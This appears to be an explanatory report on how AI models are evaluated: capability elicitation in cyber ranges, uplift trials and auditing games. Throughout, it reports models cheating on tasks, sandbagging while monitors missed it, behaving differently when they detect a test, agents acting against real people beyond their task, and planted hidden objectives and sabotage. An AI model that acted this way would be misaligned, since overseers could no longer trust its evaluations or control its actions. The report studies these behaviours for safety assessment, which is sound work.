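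The claim that a model cannot break into a well-defended company network unaided rests on GPT-5.6 Sol's failures at Zero Energy. Thesis9 reports that AISI acknowledged Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. The failures directly show only that Sol did not get in with the budget, prompts and tools AISI gave it. A developer that claims a model lacks a capability has to show that somebody competent tried to make the model succeed.

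### Elicitation

Elicitation is the work of getting a model's best performance. The easiest thing to change is the prompt, and one sentence can alter the results. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment that gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt included a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The author calls these figures tentative, and they measure conduct rather than skill, but an evaluator who tried only one wording would have missed how much Fable 5.2's behaviour depended on it.

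Agent software is the program around a model that lets it run commands, see the results and try again. It can affect the score. For example, o3 and GPT-4o did better on METR's old testing software than on its new software. Evaluators rarely have time to adapt the software to every model. According to The Decoder, AISI did not tune its tests for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and warned that its results may slightly understate what those models can do. A criminal who uses one such model every day has more reason to tune the software around it than an evaluator does.

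More attempts also help. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds on 30% of attempts, as Claude Mythos Preview did on The Last Ones, would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 short hacking challenges at least once. Whether "at least once" is the right standard depends on the attack. Someone looking for a security hole on their own computer can try a thousand times unnoticed, while someone attacking a bank may get only one try before being detected. Extra attempts also add little when a model either always solves a task or never does, a pattern METR saw in GPT-5.

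Larger computing budgets have had some of the clearest effects. With 10 million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones. With up to 100 million, AISI found that it averaged about 16. Each tenfold increase in the budget added roughly the same amount of progress, and the researchers saw no plateau. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and, as The Decoder reports, $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could easily afford to exceed a tester's cap. The number of steps completed is useful even when a model fails, because one that fails after 30 steps is much closer to success than one that fails after 3.

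Further training can bring out skills that prompting misses, or add new ones. AISI tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved state) of Mythos Preview. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that it finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap that large more than a third of the time. The newer version's 3 successes in 10 attempts at Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, are stronger evidence of improvement, because every earlier model had failed there.

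Finally, evaluators try to remove refusals, since a model that declines to attack a network gets the same zero score as one that doesn't know how. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) found that the open model Qwen3-32B complied with safety-test requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its written reasoning treated a request as a test of its ability. A tester who leaves refusals in place could mistake a large difference in willingness for a difference in skill.

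An outsider with an ordinary customer account can vary the prompts, the agent software, the number of attempts and, within limits, the budget. Retraining a closed model or removing its safeguards requires the developer's help. An assessor who did not get that help should tell readers so, because someone who stole the model could do both.

### Safety margins

Elicitation cannot prove that testers have found the maximum, so a cautious developer leaves a safety margin between the best test result and the level it considers dangerous. If the dangerous level is 50% success on a test, and better elicitation has never raised a score by more than 20 points, the developer would treat any model that scores above 30% as if it were dangerous.

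OpenAI used a similar rule in August 2026, while it was developing GPT-6 Astra. Its safety framework rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from a high-level goal. Early results were strong enough that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level, and the company scaled up its testing of safeguards before anyone had shown that the model had reached it. AISI's evidence that the model had reached that level came out in December.

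A margin is based on past gains, so it may be too small for the next one. Irregular's results for GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, show how uneven gains can be, even when a single tester compares two models. The last column divides Astra's odds of success (successes per failure) by Sol's.

| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy challenges | 14% | 63% | 10.5 |
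| Medium challenges | 15% | 30% | 2.4 |
| Hard challenges | 17% | 39% | 3.1 |
| Multi-stage attack scenarios | 27% | 59% | 3.9 |

A developer who knew only the gain on medium challenges and applied it to the easy ones would have expected Astra to score about 28% on them, but it scored 63%. Odds are a better basis for a margin than percentage points, because scores near zero rise slowly even when ability is rising steadily. But the odds still grew four times as much on one set of challenges as on another.

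These are gains from one model to the next, so they matter most when a developer wants to extend an old conclusion to a new model. A margin for a single model has to cover better prompts, better tools and larger budgets that may become available after the assessor has signed. AISI's forecasts were too low several times in 2026. An assessor who relies on a margin should report which past gains it came from and set a date for retesting.

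### The Zero Energy test

Zero Energy simulates the computer network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Constantin, AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The builders listed the ways an attacker might get in and defended against them, as a careful company would. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the aim was to find out whether a model could discover and exploit a route that nobody had planted.

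When assessors don't plant a route into the test network, a success is more impressive, but a failure is harder to interpret because there may have been no way in. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures became informative only after two other models got in, which proved that a route existed.

Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took place between 10 and 13 November 2026, shortly before OpenAI released the model. AISI switched off the cyber safeguards on all three models and gave them no internet access. An infrastructure fault unrelated to the model cut short one of GPT-6 Astra's twelve runs.

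| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs that succeeded | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time to success | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost of a success | – | $429 | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve independent runs, which gives 95% confidence that its success rate under these conditions is above 78%. A shorter time limit could have misled the testers. At least 6 of GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes took 42.6 hours or longer, so if AISI had stopped every run after a day, it would have recorded most of the 11 as failures.

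Besides applying known techniques, both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its ranges before. Some news reports contrasted GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took five hours, with the five months AISI had needed to build the network. Thesis9 objects that this compares breaking into a network with building one, and AISI did not time human attackers on the same task.

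Zero Energy had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders. The result therefore provides no evidence about whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access or do serious damage in a company with a security team. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15 hours and ran experiments on the network during that time, which a good security team might well have noticed. How much defenders would help is uncertain, since adding AI defenders in experiments on other cyber ranges reduced AI attackers' success rates by 0 to 55%.

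The set-up error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no passwords, but they were roughly in the position of an attacker who already has a foothold inside the company. The successes therefore show that the Astra models can turn a foothold into control of the network, but not whether they could have gained it themselves. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

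Other conditions made the models' task harder or less like a real attack. The models had no internet access, which a real attacker would have. The simulated company had no cloud systems and no real users to deceive, which removed some common ways to break in but also left a smaller network to search.

The head start and the missing security team made the test easier, which weakens the claim that GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a well-defended company but not the claim that GPT-5.6 Sol cannot. The lack of internet access and the limits on time and tokens made the test harder, which weakens the claim about Sol but not the one about Astra. On balance, the evidence about Astra is strong for a hardened network where the attacker already has a foothold and there is no security team. The evidence about Sol is much weaker, because AISI has published no attempt to get Sol's best performance on this range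 and regards even the Astra results as a minimum.

### Models that react to being tested

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and the simplest way to measure it is to count how often a model mentions being tested. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic found such remarks in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The two tests differed, so the figures don't measure growth in evaluation awareness, but testers can no longer assume that such a model treats their scenarios as real.

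A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. According to the website Live in the Future, a tool that reads Claude's internal activity found signs of this awareness in 26% of runs on a coding benchmark, 16% of runs in a safety test and fewer than 1% of real conversations. The model almost never put the suspicion into words. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, by Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, reports that internal signs of awareness grew steadily with model size across 15 open models. Measurements on other open models have not always shown such steady growth.

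In August 2026 Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues published an experiment with the research organisation Transluce that kept the task fixed and changed only who the user appeared to be. They worked mainly in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which includes the user's e-mail address in the text the model reads. They created 280 user identities, 70 each for well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. The invented colleagues let them separate the effect of a famous name from that of an employer.

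The identity was irrelevant to the right answer on all four tasks. The models predicted what they would do in an ethical dilemma, estimated their chance of solving hard exam questions, graded other answers and responded to borderline harmful requests. They completed 100 items per task under each identity. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the grading task and Claude Sonnet 5 did the other three.

When the user was a well-known AI figure rather than an ordinary user, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had predicted, and its estimate of its chance of answering hard questions correctly was 1.5 points lower. The invented colleagues produced smaller shifts in the same direction. Some individuals had far larger effects. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in its own predictions fell by 5 points. Claude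 was also 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious when they came from Askell, and 14 points more likely when they came from the linguist Emily Bender.

There was almost no sign of this in Claude's written reasoning. A second model read the available reasoning from 14,066 trials and found that 1.5% mentioned testing and 0.84% mentioned who the user was. Zhong and colleagues then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Confidence fell in 22 of them, and the fall was statistically significant in 16. Older models often mentioned the user in their reasoning. GLM-4.6 did so in 64% of cases and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%. The latest GPT and Claude models did so in less than 3% of cases, but their behaviour still shifted.

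The average effects are small, and most of the tasks measured opinions. The models estimated their chance of solving hard problems but did not try to solve them, so the experiment does not show that a famous tester gets lower capability scores. The person with the largest effect also differed between models. In a full repetition on GLM-5.2, Eliezer Yudkowsky had the largest effect and Askell ranked 45th, so no assessor could correct for identity by subtracting a fixed amount. The result still matters for testing, because many tests use invented people and companies, and the model may see a tester's own work address. An assessor can repeat part of a test under several identities for little more than the cost of the extra runs.

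Evaluation awareness can make a model look worse as well as better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was correct. This may help explain peralice's finding, because the added line told Fable 5.2 that the benchmark measured its behaviour.

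Models can also underperform on purpose. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that GPT-6 Astra did so on some of OpenAI's safety research tasks, and that the company's monitors mostly missed it.

### Remedies

The most obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic, and Anthropic called Sonnet 4.5's remarks an urgent sign that it should. AISI went further in one study and used a real system. For two weeks, its staff had several models search for configuration mistakes in a trial copy of its own research platform. AISI reports that they found a previously unknown flaw that let an attacker impersonate other users. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a similar study by a government cyber defence unit. In both studies, the models were helping the defenders with the owner's permission, which is easier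 to arrange than a realistic attack.

Realistic tests can also put outsiders at risk. AISI used to give models internet access in some hacking tests because attackers have it. In a small number of runs, agents used it to act against real people, well beyond their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access and began monitoring runs as they happened. A closed network protects outsiders, but it is easier for a model to recognise as a test and may keep the model from showing its full capabilities.

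Evidence from a model's internal activity does not depend on what the model writes. Anthropic selected the main case studies for one of its audits from transcripts in which the model did not mention a test, and acknowledged that this was far from enough. The 26% figure for silent awareness supports that caution. Researchers can also alter a model's internal activity to suppress its recognition of a test, then see whether its behaviour changes. Zhuang and Aranguri object to treating evaluation awareness as a single quantity that can be turned down. A model that thinks its skill is being tested tends to comply, while one that thinks its limits are being tested may refuse, so suppressing both thoughts could raise or lower the score. These methods need access to the model's internals that most outside assessors lack, and an internal sign of awareness is not evidence that the model held anything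 back.

Comparing test results with real use comes closest to showing what a relying party wants to know. OpenAI has begun tracking the gap that Hsu and Arnesen measured, and its *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes simulated deployment and monitoring of real deployment alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits. The comparison works well for everyday conduct, such as whether an agent respects a warning, because real use contains many examples. It is much less useful for the network claim. Customers use the model with its safeguards on, and few have a legitimate reason to ask it to take over a hardened company network. If GPT-5.6 Sol's records contained no such attack, the most likely explanation would be that nobody had seriously tried.

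## Experiments with people: what a model adds to human performance

Many claims about a model are about what people can do with it. A developer might say that its model gives a beginner no real help in making a biological weapon, or that it makes programmers faster. Testing the model alone cannot settle either claim, because the beginner may misunderstand a correct answer, and the programmer may spend longer checking the model's code than it would have taken to write it by hand.

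Researchers use "uplift" to mean the improvement in a person's performance from having the model, but they don't all use the word in the same way. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND uses it for any gain in human performance, and AISI for the help that bad actors could get with harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for the gain from one version of a model to the next. The meaning of "no significant uplift" in a developer's report therefore depends on which comparison the developer made.

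### How a trial measures uplift

The standard method is a randomised controlled trial. Researchers recruit people and randomly choose which of them may use the model. If the groups are large enough, they will be similar in skill and motivation, so a difference in their results probably comes from the model. Comparisons without random assignment are harder to interpret. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a hacking contest in which 120 teams with AI agents completed challenges at a significantly higher rate than 958 human-only teams. The teams chose whether to use AI, and those that did may have been stronger to begin with.

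The control group needs tools too, usually an ordinary web search, so the trial measures only what the model adds to those tools. Keeping AI away from this group is difficult because search engines now display AI-written answers and participants can open a chatbot at home. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 researchers who had run such trials. One expected far more cheating than in a drug trial, where the control group can rarely get the drug. Some researchers block AI websites, and some offer an amnesty at the end so that they can exclude the data of anyone who admits to cheating.

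Researchers should choose the main outcome before the trial starts so they can't later pick whichever result looks best. Participants always know whether they have a model, and their expectations may affect how hard they try. Graders don't need to know, so careful researchers blind them by hiding which group produced each piece of work.

A rise in success from 5% to 17% can be expressed as an uplift of 12 percentage points, a ratio of success rates of 3.4, or an odds ratio of 3.9.

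### How many people a trial needs

If a share p₁ of the control group and a share p₂ of the model group would succeed, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

people. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when the model has no effect. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For a rise from 10% to 20%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.25/0.01 = 196, or about 200 people in each group. A rise from 10% to 40% would take only about 30. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a stricter limit of 0.5% on false alarms for new claims, which would raise the 200 to about 330.

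Most trials have been smaller. The median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had 110 participants in total. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, lists a laboratory trial by Anthropic with 8 people and another pilot with 5 in each group. With groups of 5, a difference is statistically significant only if one group has at least four more successes than the other. Finding no significant uplift with so few people is therefore almost no evidence that a model is harmless.

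The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) therefore asks developers to state what a small trial has the power to show. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that such studies should drop statistical tests and describe in detail how AI changes what people do. A good description can explain why users fail, but an assessor could not use it to put a limit on a model's effect.

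### Novices in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published laboratory trial of this kind, which the research organisation Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience and worked alone on five tasks that together model much of the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the web and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual filters for dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the web, with AI tools blocked on their devices and network. Everyone first received four hours of training in using language models. Two coordinators mixed the samples from both groups, and staff then assessed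 them without knowing which group each came from.

Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) succeeded at all three core tasks, which was the main outcome. The ratio of the success rates was 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the models could have cut success by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds.

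Other outcomes were more favourable to the models. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and a trial would need about 200 people in each group to detect it reliably. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the share of people who completed the step was higher in the model group for 21 of them. After seeing the low completion rates, they combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

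Benchmarks had suggested a much larger effect. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR, notes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. An experiment from the same period, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), helps to explain the difference. The researchers gave 57 novices biology questions and computer tasks, with or without models. Ten of the novices alternated between the two conditions in a fixed order instead of being assigned at random. Accuracy was about 5% without models and 17% with them. Zhang and colleagues call this "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is the ratio of the odds (interval 2.63 to 6.87), and accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.4.

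Both studies tested novices with models from mid-2025, so the age of the models can't explain why the results differ. The type of task probably matters more. Models can answer a written question directly, but laboratory work also requires manual skill and the ability to notice when something looks wrong. Both groups in the laboratory study rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus with AI as with the web alone, which fits this explanation. AISI has also said that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI. That does not by itself show uplift, since five people in Active Site's trial completed the core tasks without AI.

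Users' skill also explains part of the gap. On one molecular biology test, Zhang and colleagues' novices scored 25% with models, while a model alone scored 49%, so they would have scored higher by copying its answers. In the laboratory, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image. But participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture, so heavier use alone would probably not have closed the gap. Scoring also contributed, because the main outcome gave no credit for the steps on which the model group was ahead.

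Developers already act on results like these. In a trial about acquiring biological weapons, Anthropic measured uplift ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. According to Zhang and colleagues, trials of this kind contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Opus 4 under stricter safety measures. An assessor reviewing that decision should know that the trial was more like the computer tasks, where uplift is large, than the laboratory work, where uplift has been hard to detect.

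### Experienced programmers

METR's trial of software developers randomized tasks instead of people. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, asked 16 developers to list real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each of the 246 tasks they completed, a random draw decided whether they could use AI. Every developer worked under both conditions, so differences in skill between developers mattered much less and the trial could be small.

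Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time and afterwards still believed it had saved 20%, so a survey of them would have wrongly indicated a speedup.

Other evidence had been more favourable to AI. In one earlier trial, programmers using AI built a very basic web server 56% faster, but this was a small task that resembles much of the text models learn from. The projects in METR's trial averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards. Developers there reported that the models lacked knowledge the developers had picked up over the years.

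In early tests by Becker and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet working alone often got the main function of a task right but left out documentation or tests that the project required. An automatic check of the main function would count such work as a success, even though a developer would still have to add what was missing.

Inexperience with AI is a less convincing explanation, because developers who had already used the main AI tool were slowed down about as much as the others. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five, but had too little data to separate those five reliably.

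The trial's results conflict less with METR's own benchmark than they appear to. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the main models in the trial, had a 50% time horizon of about an hour, based on how long tasks take people who are new to them. The trial's tasks took about two hours on average for people who knew the project well, and would have taken newcomers longer. There was therefore no reason to expect, based on the time horizon, that the model would complete most of them.

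### When people refuse to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial took 18% less time on tasks with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more). The new recruits took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved.

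Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made it hard to tell how long a task had taken.

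Suppose the tasks developers withhold from a trial account for 30% of their working time, and AI would halve the time those tasks take. If AI saves 4% on the remaining tasks, the trial will show a saving of 4%, although the true figure is about 18%. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* gives METR's overall estimate as a 6% speedup, and reaches about 20% under assumptions chosen to favour large gains among the missing tasks and developers.

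Randomization cannot correct for people and tasks that were never in the experiment. The problem will probably grow as models improve, because the people who benefit most from them have the most to lose from working without them. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, as well as fixed tasks that developers cannot choose. Records of everyday programming include the tasks missing from these experiments but lack a randomized control group.

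### Beginners and hackers

AISI commissioned RAND to run a similar trial in cybersecurity, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Researchers gave 157 people three simulated attacks to carry out, and about half could use chatbots such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Most differences in completion between people with and without AI were not significant. On the easiest attack, AI raised the success rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among people with technical skills. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI.

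RAND published these results on 28 May 2026. Four weeks later it published *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), for which the researchers gave the same challenges to the agent Claude Code, running newer models. The agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no real hacking knowledge, and the researchers stepped in only when a process got stuck.

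The participants had used chatbots and had to carry out the advice themselves, whereas Claude Code ran the commands itself. It also used newer models, so the two studies can't show how much of the improvement came from the agent software. Refusals also held participants back. Half of those with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of that group needed three or more follow-ups. The newer models were available by April, so the trial's results were already out of date when RAND published them in May.

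For tasks done entirely on a computer, an assessor should test the model alone before paying for a trial with people. If an agent can complete the whole attack, so can anyone able to install and start it, and a trial in which novices did worse would mainly show that they had not learned to use it. A trial is still worthwhile if the agent fails, because a person may be able to complete a step that it can't.

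### What an assessor can conclude from a trial

A developer that claims its model adds little to a person's abilities should state in advance the largest uplift it considers acceptable and show that the whole confidence interval lies below that limit. Reporting that a difference was not statistically significant is not enough. Suppose the limit is 10 percentage points and 10% of people succeed without the model. If the model has no effect, a trial with about 140 people in each group has an 80% chance of ruling out an uplift that large.

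The difference in Active Site's main outcome lies, by a rough calculation, between −9 and +6 percentage points. The trial therefore supports the claim that mid-2025 models added less than 10 points to novices' chance of completing the core tasks in eight weeks. The models could still have doubled a small chance, which could matter more if many people tried.

Deciding how much uplift is acceptable requires a judgement about risk. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes an attempt to link uplift to risk, in which forecasters predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. Such predictions are uncertain, but relying parties that collect them before a trial can't adjust their standard to suit the result.

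Participants also differ from the people an assessor worries about. They are volunteers, and most have had little time to learn how to use a model well. Like other tests, a trial may therefore understate what the model makes possible. Teams of experts could be more dangerous than novices, but they are harder to recruit, and success at original research is harder to define.

### Making trials faster

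Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year. Developers released four new leading models while it ran. At the same cost per participant, a trial with 200 people in each group would cost about $5 million, though probably less because most costs are fixed. A good biology benchmark can cost as much to create, but evaluators can rerun it on the next model within days.

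The trial author writing for METR proposes running large trials every six months, or a continuous trial that keeps recruiting people as new models come out. A continuous trial would reuse its laboratory, staff and tasks, so adding a model would be fairly cheap. The trial would still need new control participants, because the web and people's familiarity with AI keep changing. Developers could help by keeping a fixed version of each model available until the trial ends. In Active Site's trial, participants gained access to GPT-5 and then Claude Opus 4.1 partway through, so the result reflects a changing set of models.

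Researchers can also save time by concentrating on the bottlenecks, the steps where most attackers get stuck, as Aguirre and colleagues recommend. A trial of one such step might take days instead of weeks and would produce enough successes to compare. But one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees warned that a model that doesn't help with that step may still help with another route to the same goal.

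For ordinary work, companies could turn a product release into an experiment. Many already give a new tool to some customers before others. If they chose the order at random, they could compare the two groups at little extra cost, and without asking anyone to give up a tool they already had. This would work for testing claims about programmers' speed, but not claims about weapons.

Between trials, assessors could use benchmark scores to estimate what a new model adds to a novice's work, if researchers knew how scores relate to uplift. To find out, researchers would have to run the same benchmarks on every model used in a trial and check whether higher scores went with larger gains for people. Active Site's trial provides one result, for a group of models that participants could mix freely. Researchers would need several more results, from trials with different models and the same tasks, to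 establish the relationship.

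## Trials of the audit methods themselves

When an auditor finds nothing wrong with a model, a buyer should first ask how often the auditor's method detects flaws that exist. Audits of real models cannot measure this, because nobody knows what the auditor missed. Researchers therefore run trials in which one team trains a model to have a particular flaw, such as inventing citations, and a second team looks for the flaw without knowing what it is. Safety researchers call the flawed model a model organism and the exercise an auditing game. The better trials also include sound models, to identify methods that catch every flawed model only because they flag all models.

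### What a clean result is worth

Sensitivity is the share of real flaws that a method finds, and specificity is the share of sound systems that it correctly passes. Suppose 10% of models have a certain flaw, and an assessor uses a method with a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 95%. In 1,000 audits, the assessor would on average get these results:

| | Flawed models | Sound models | Total |
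|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 75 | 45 | 120 |
| Clean result | 25 | 855 | 880 |

Of the 880 models with a clean result, 25 are flawed, so a clean result lowers the chance of a flaw from 10% to about 2.8%. Of the 120 alarms, 75 are correct, so an alarm raises the chance to about 62%. More than a third of the alarms are false, although the method flags only one sound model in twenty, because there are nine times as many sound models as flawed ones. For a clean result, the formula is the one for a failed capability test with specificity added:

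P(flaw | clean) = P(flaw) × (1 − sensitivity) / [P(flaw) × (1 − sensitivity) + P(no flaw) × specificity]

If the sensitivity is only 30%, the auditor misses 70 of the 100 flawed models, and a clean result lowers the chance of a flaw only from 10% to 7.6%. The auditor could truthfully write "we found no flaw" in both cases, so a buyer needs to know the method's sensitivity as well as the result.

### Human teams

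The best-known trial is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic. The researchers trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Four teams that did not know this then investigated the model, and three found the hidden objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). The team that failed could use the model only through an ordinary interface, while the other three also had its weights and training data.

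Three of the four teams succeeded, which gives an estimated sensitivity of 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 99%. All four teams examined the same model, so their results provide little evidence about detecting other flaws. The game included no sound model, so it could not measure specificity.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder AISI game that included sound models. Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability. One team prepared two models that underperformed on some tests and three sound models with odd but harmless habits. The other team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and measuring the models' internal activity. It caught one of the two sandbaggers but wrongly accused all three sound models, so it judged only one of the five correctly. After 80 more hours, in which it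 could also retrain the models, it judged two correctly, slightly below the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

Retraining on a single correct answer restored the full performance of every sandbagging model, but it sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers do this kind of training before measuring capabilities. An assessor could then get a more trustworthy score without having to decide whether the model had been sandbagging. The researchers caution that the training may work less well on models that sandbag for reasons of their own. They also consider one team of auditors and ten models, including five from a practice game, too few to estimate detection rates.

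### Automated auditors

An AI agent can repeat an auditing game because it starts afresh each time, whereas people know the answer after playing once. Researchers can therefore measure how often an agent succeeds at the same audit. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes three auditing agents. One investigated the model from the four-team game and found its hidden objective in 13% of attempts. When the researchers ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agent, so the agent may do worse on an unfamiliar model. Another agent wrote tests for a behaviour that a researcher had named, and 88% of its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The third searched for any worrying behaviour and found 7 of 10 planted ones, but a person had to review the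 many suspicious conversations it produced.

Anthropic has released Petri, a public tool for broad searches of this kind. A researcher writes short instructions for each scenario, an AI auditor turns them into a long conversation with the model being tested, and other AI models score the conversations and pick out the most worrying for human review. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, as well as measures to make the model less likely to detect that it is being tested.

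In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested how well such a search works as part of Anthropic's own audits. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work, without training them to hide it, and added two versions that were not saboteurs. An internal edition of Petri produced about 2,100 conversations with each model. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then correctly judged all five in the two hours allowed. The automated reports and scores alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The tool had flagged incriminating conversations with the other two, but that evidence disappeared when it summarised and averaged thousands of results.

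This is good evidence that the audit can catch a model that sabotages openly, and that someone should read the worst conversations. But it says little about the detection rate, because three catches in three tries are compatible with a sensitivity as low as 37%. Two correct passes in two tries are likewise compatible with a specificity as low as 22%.

AuditBench allows more precise comparisons. It consists of 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and listed ten guesses about its planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues counted a success if any guess was right. Some tools were black-box, using only the model's inputs and outputs, and others were white-box, using its internals as well.

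| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Summaries of Petri conversations | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts by a second AI model | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with prompts by a second AI model | Black-box | 53.2% |
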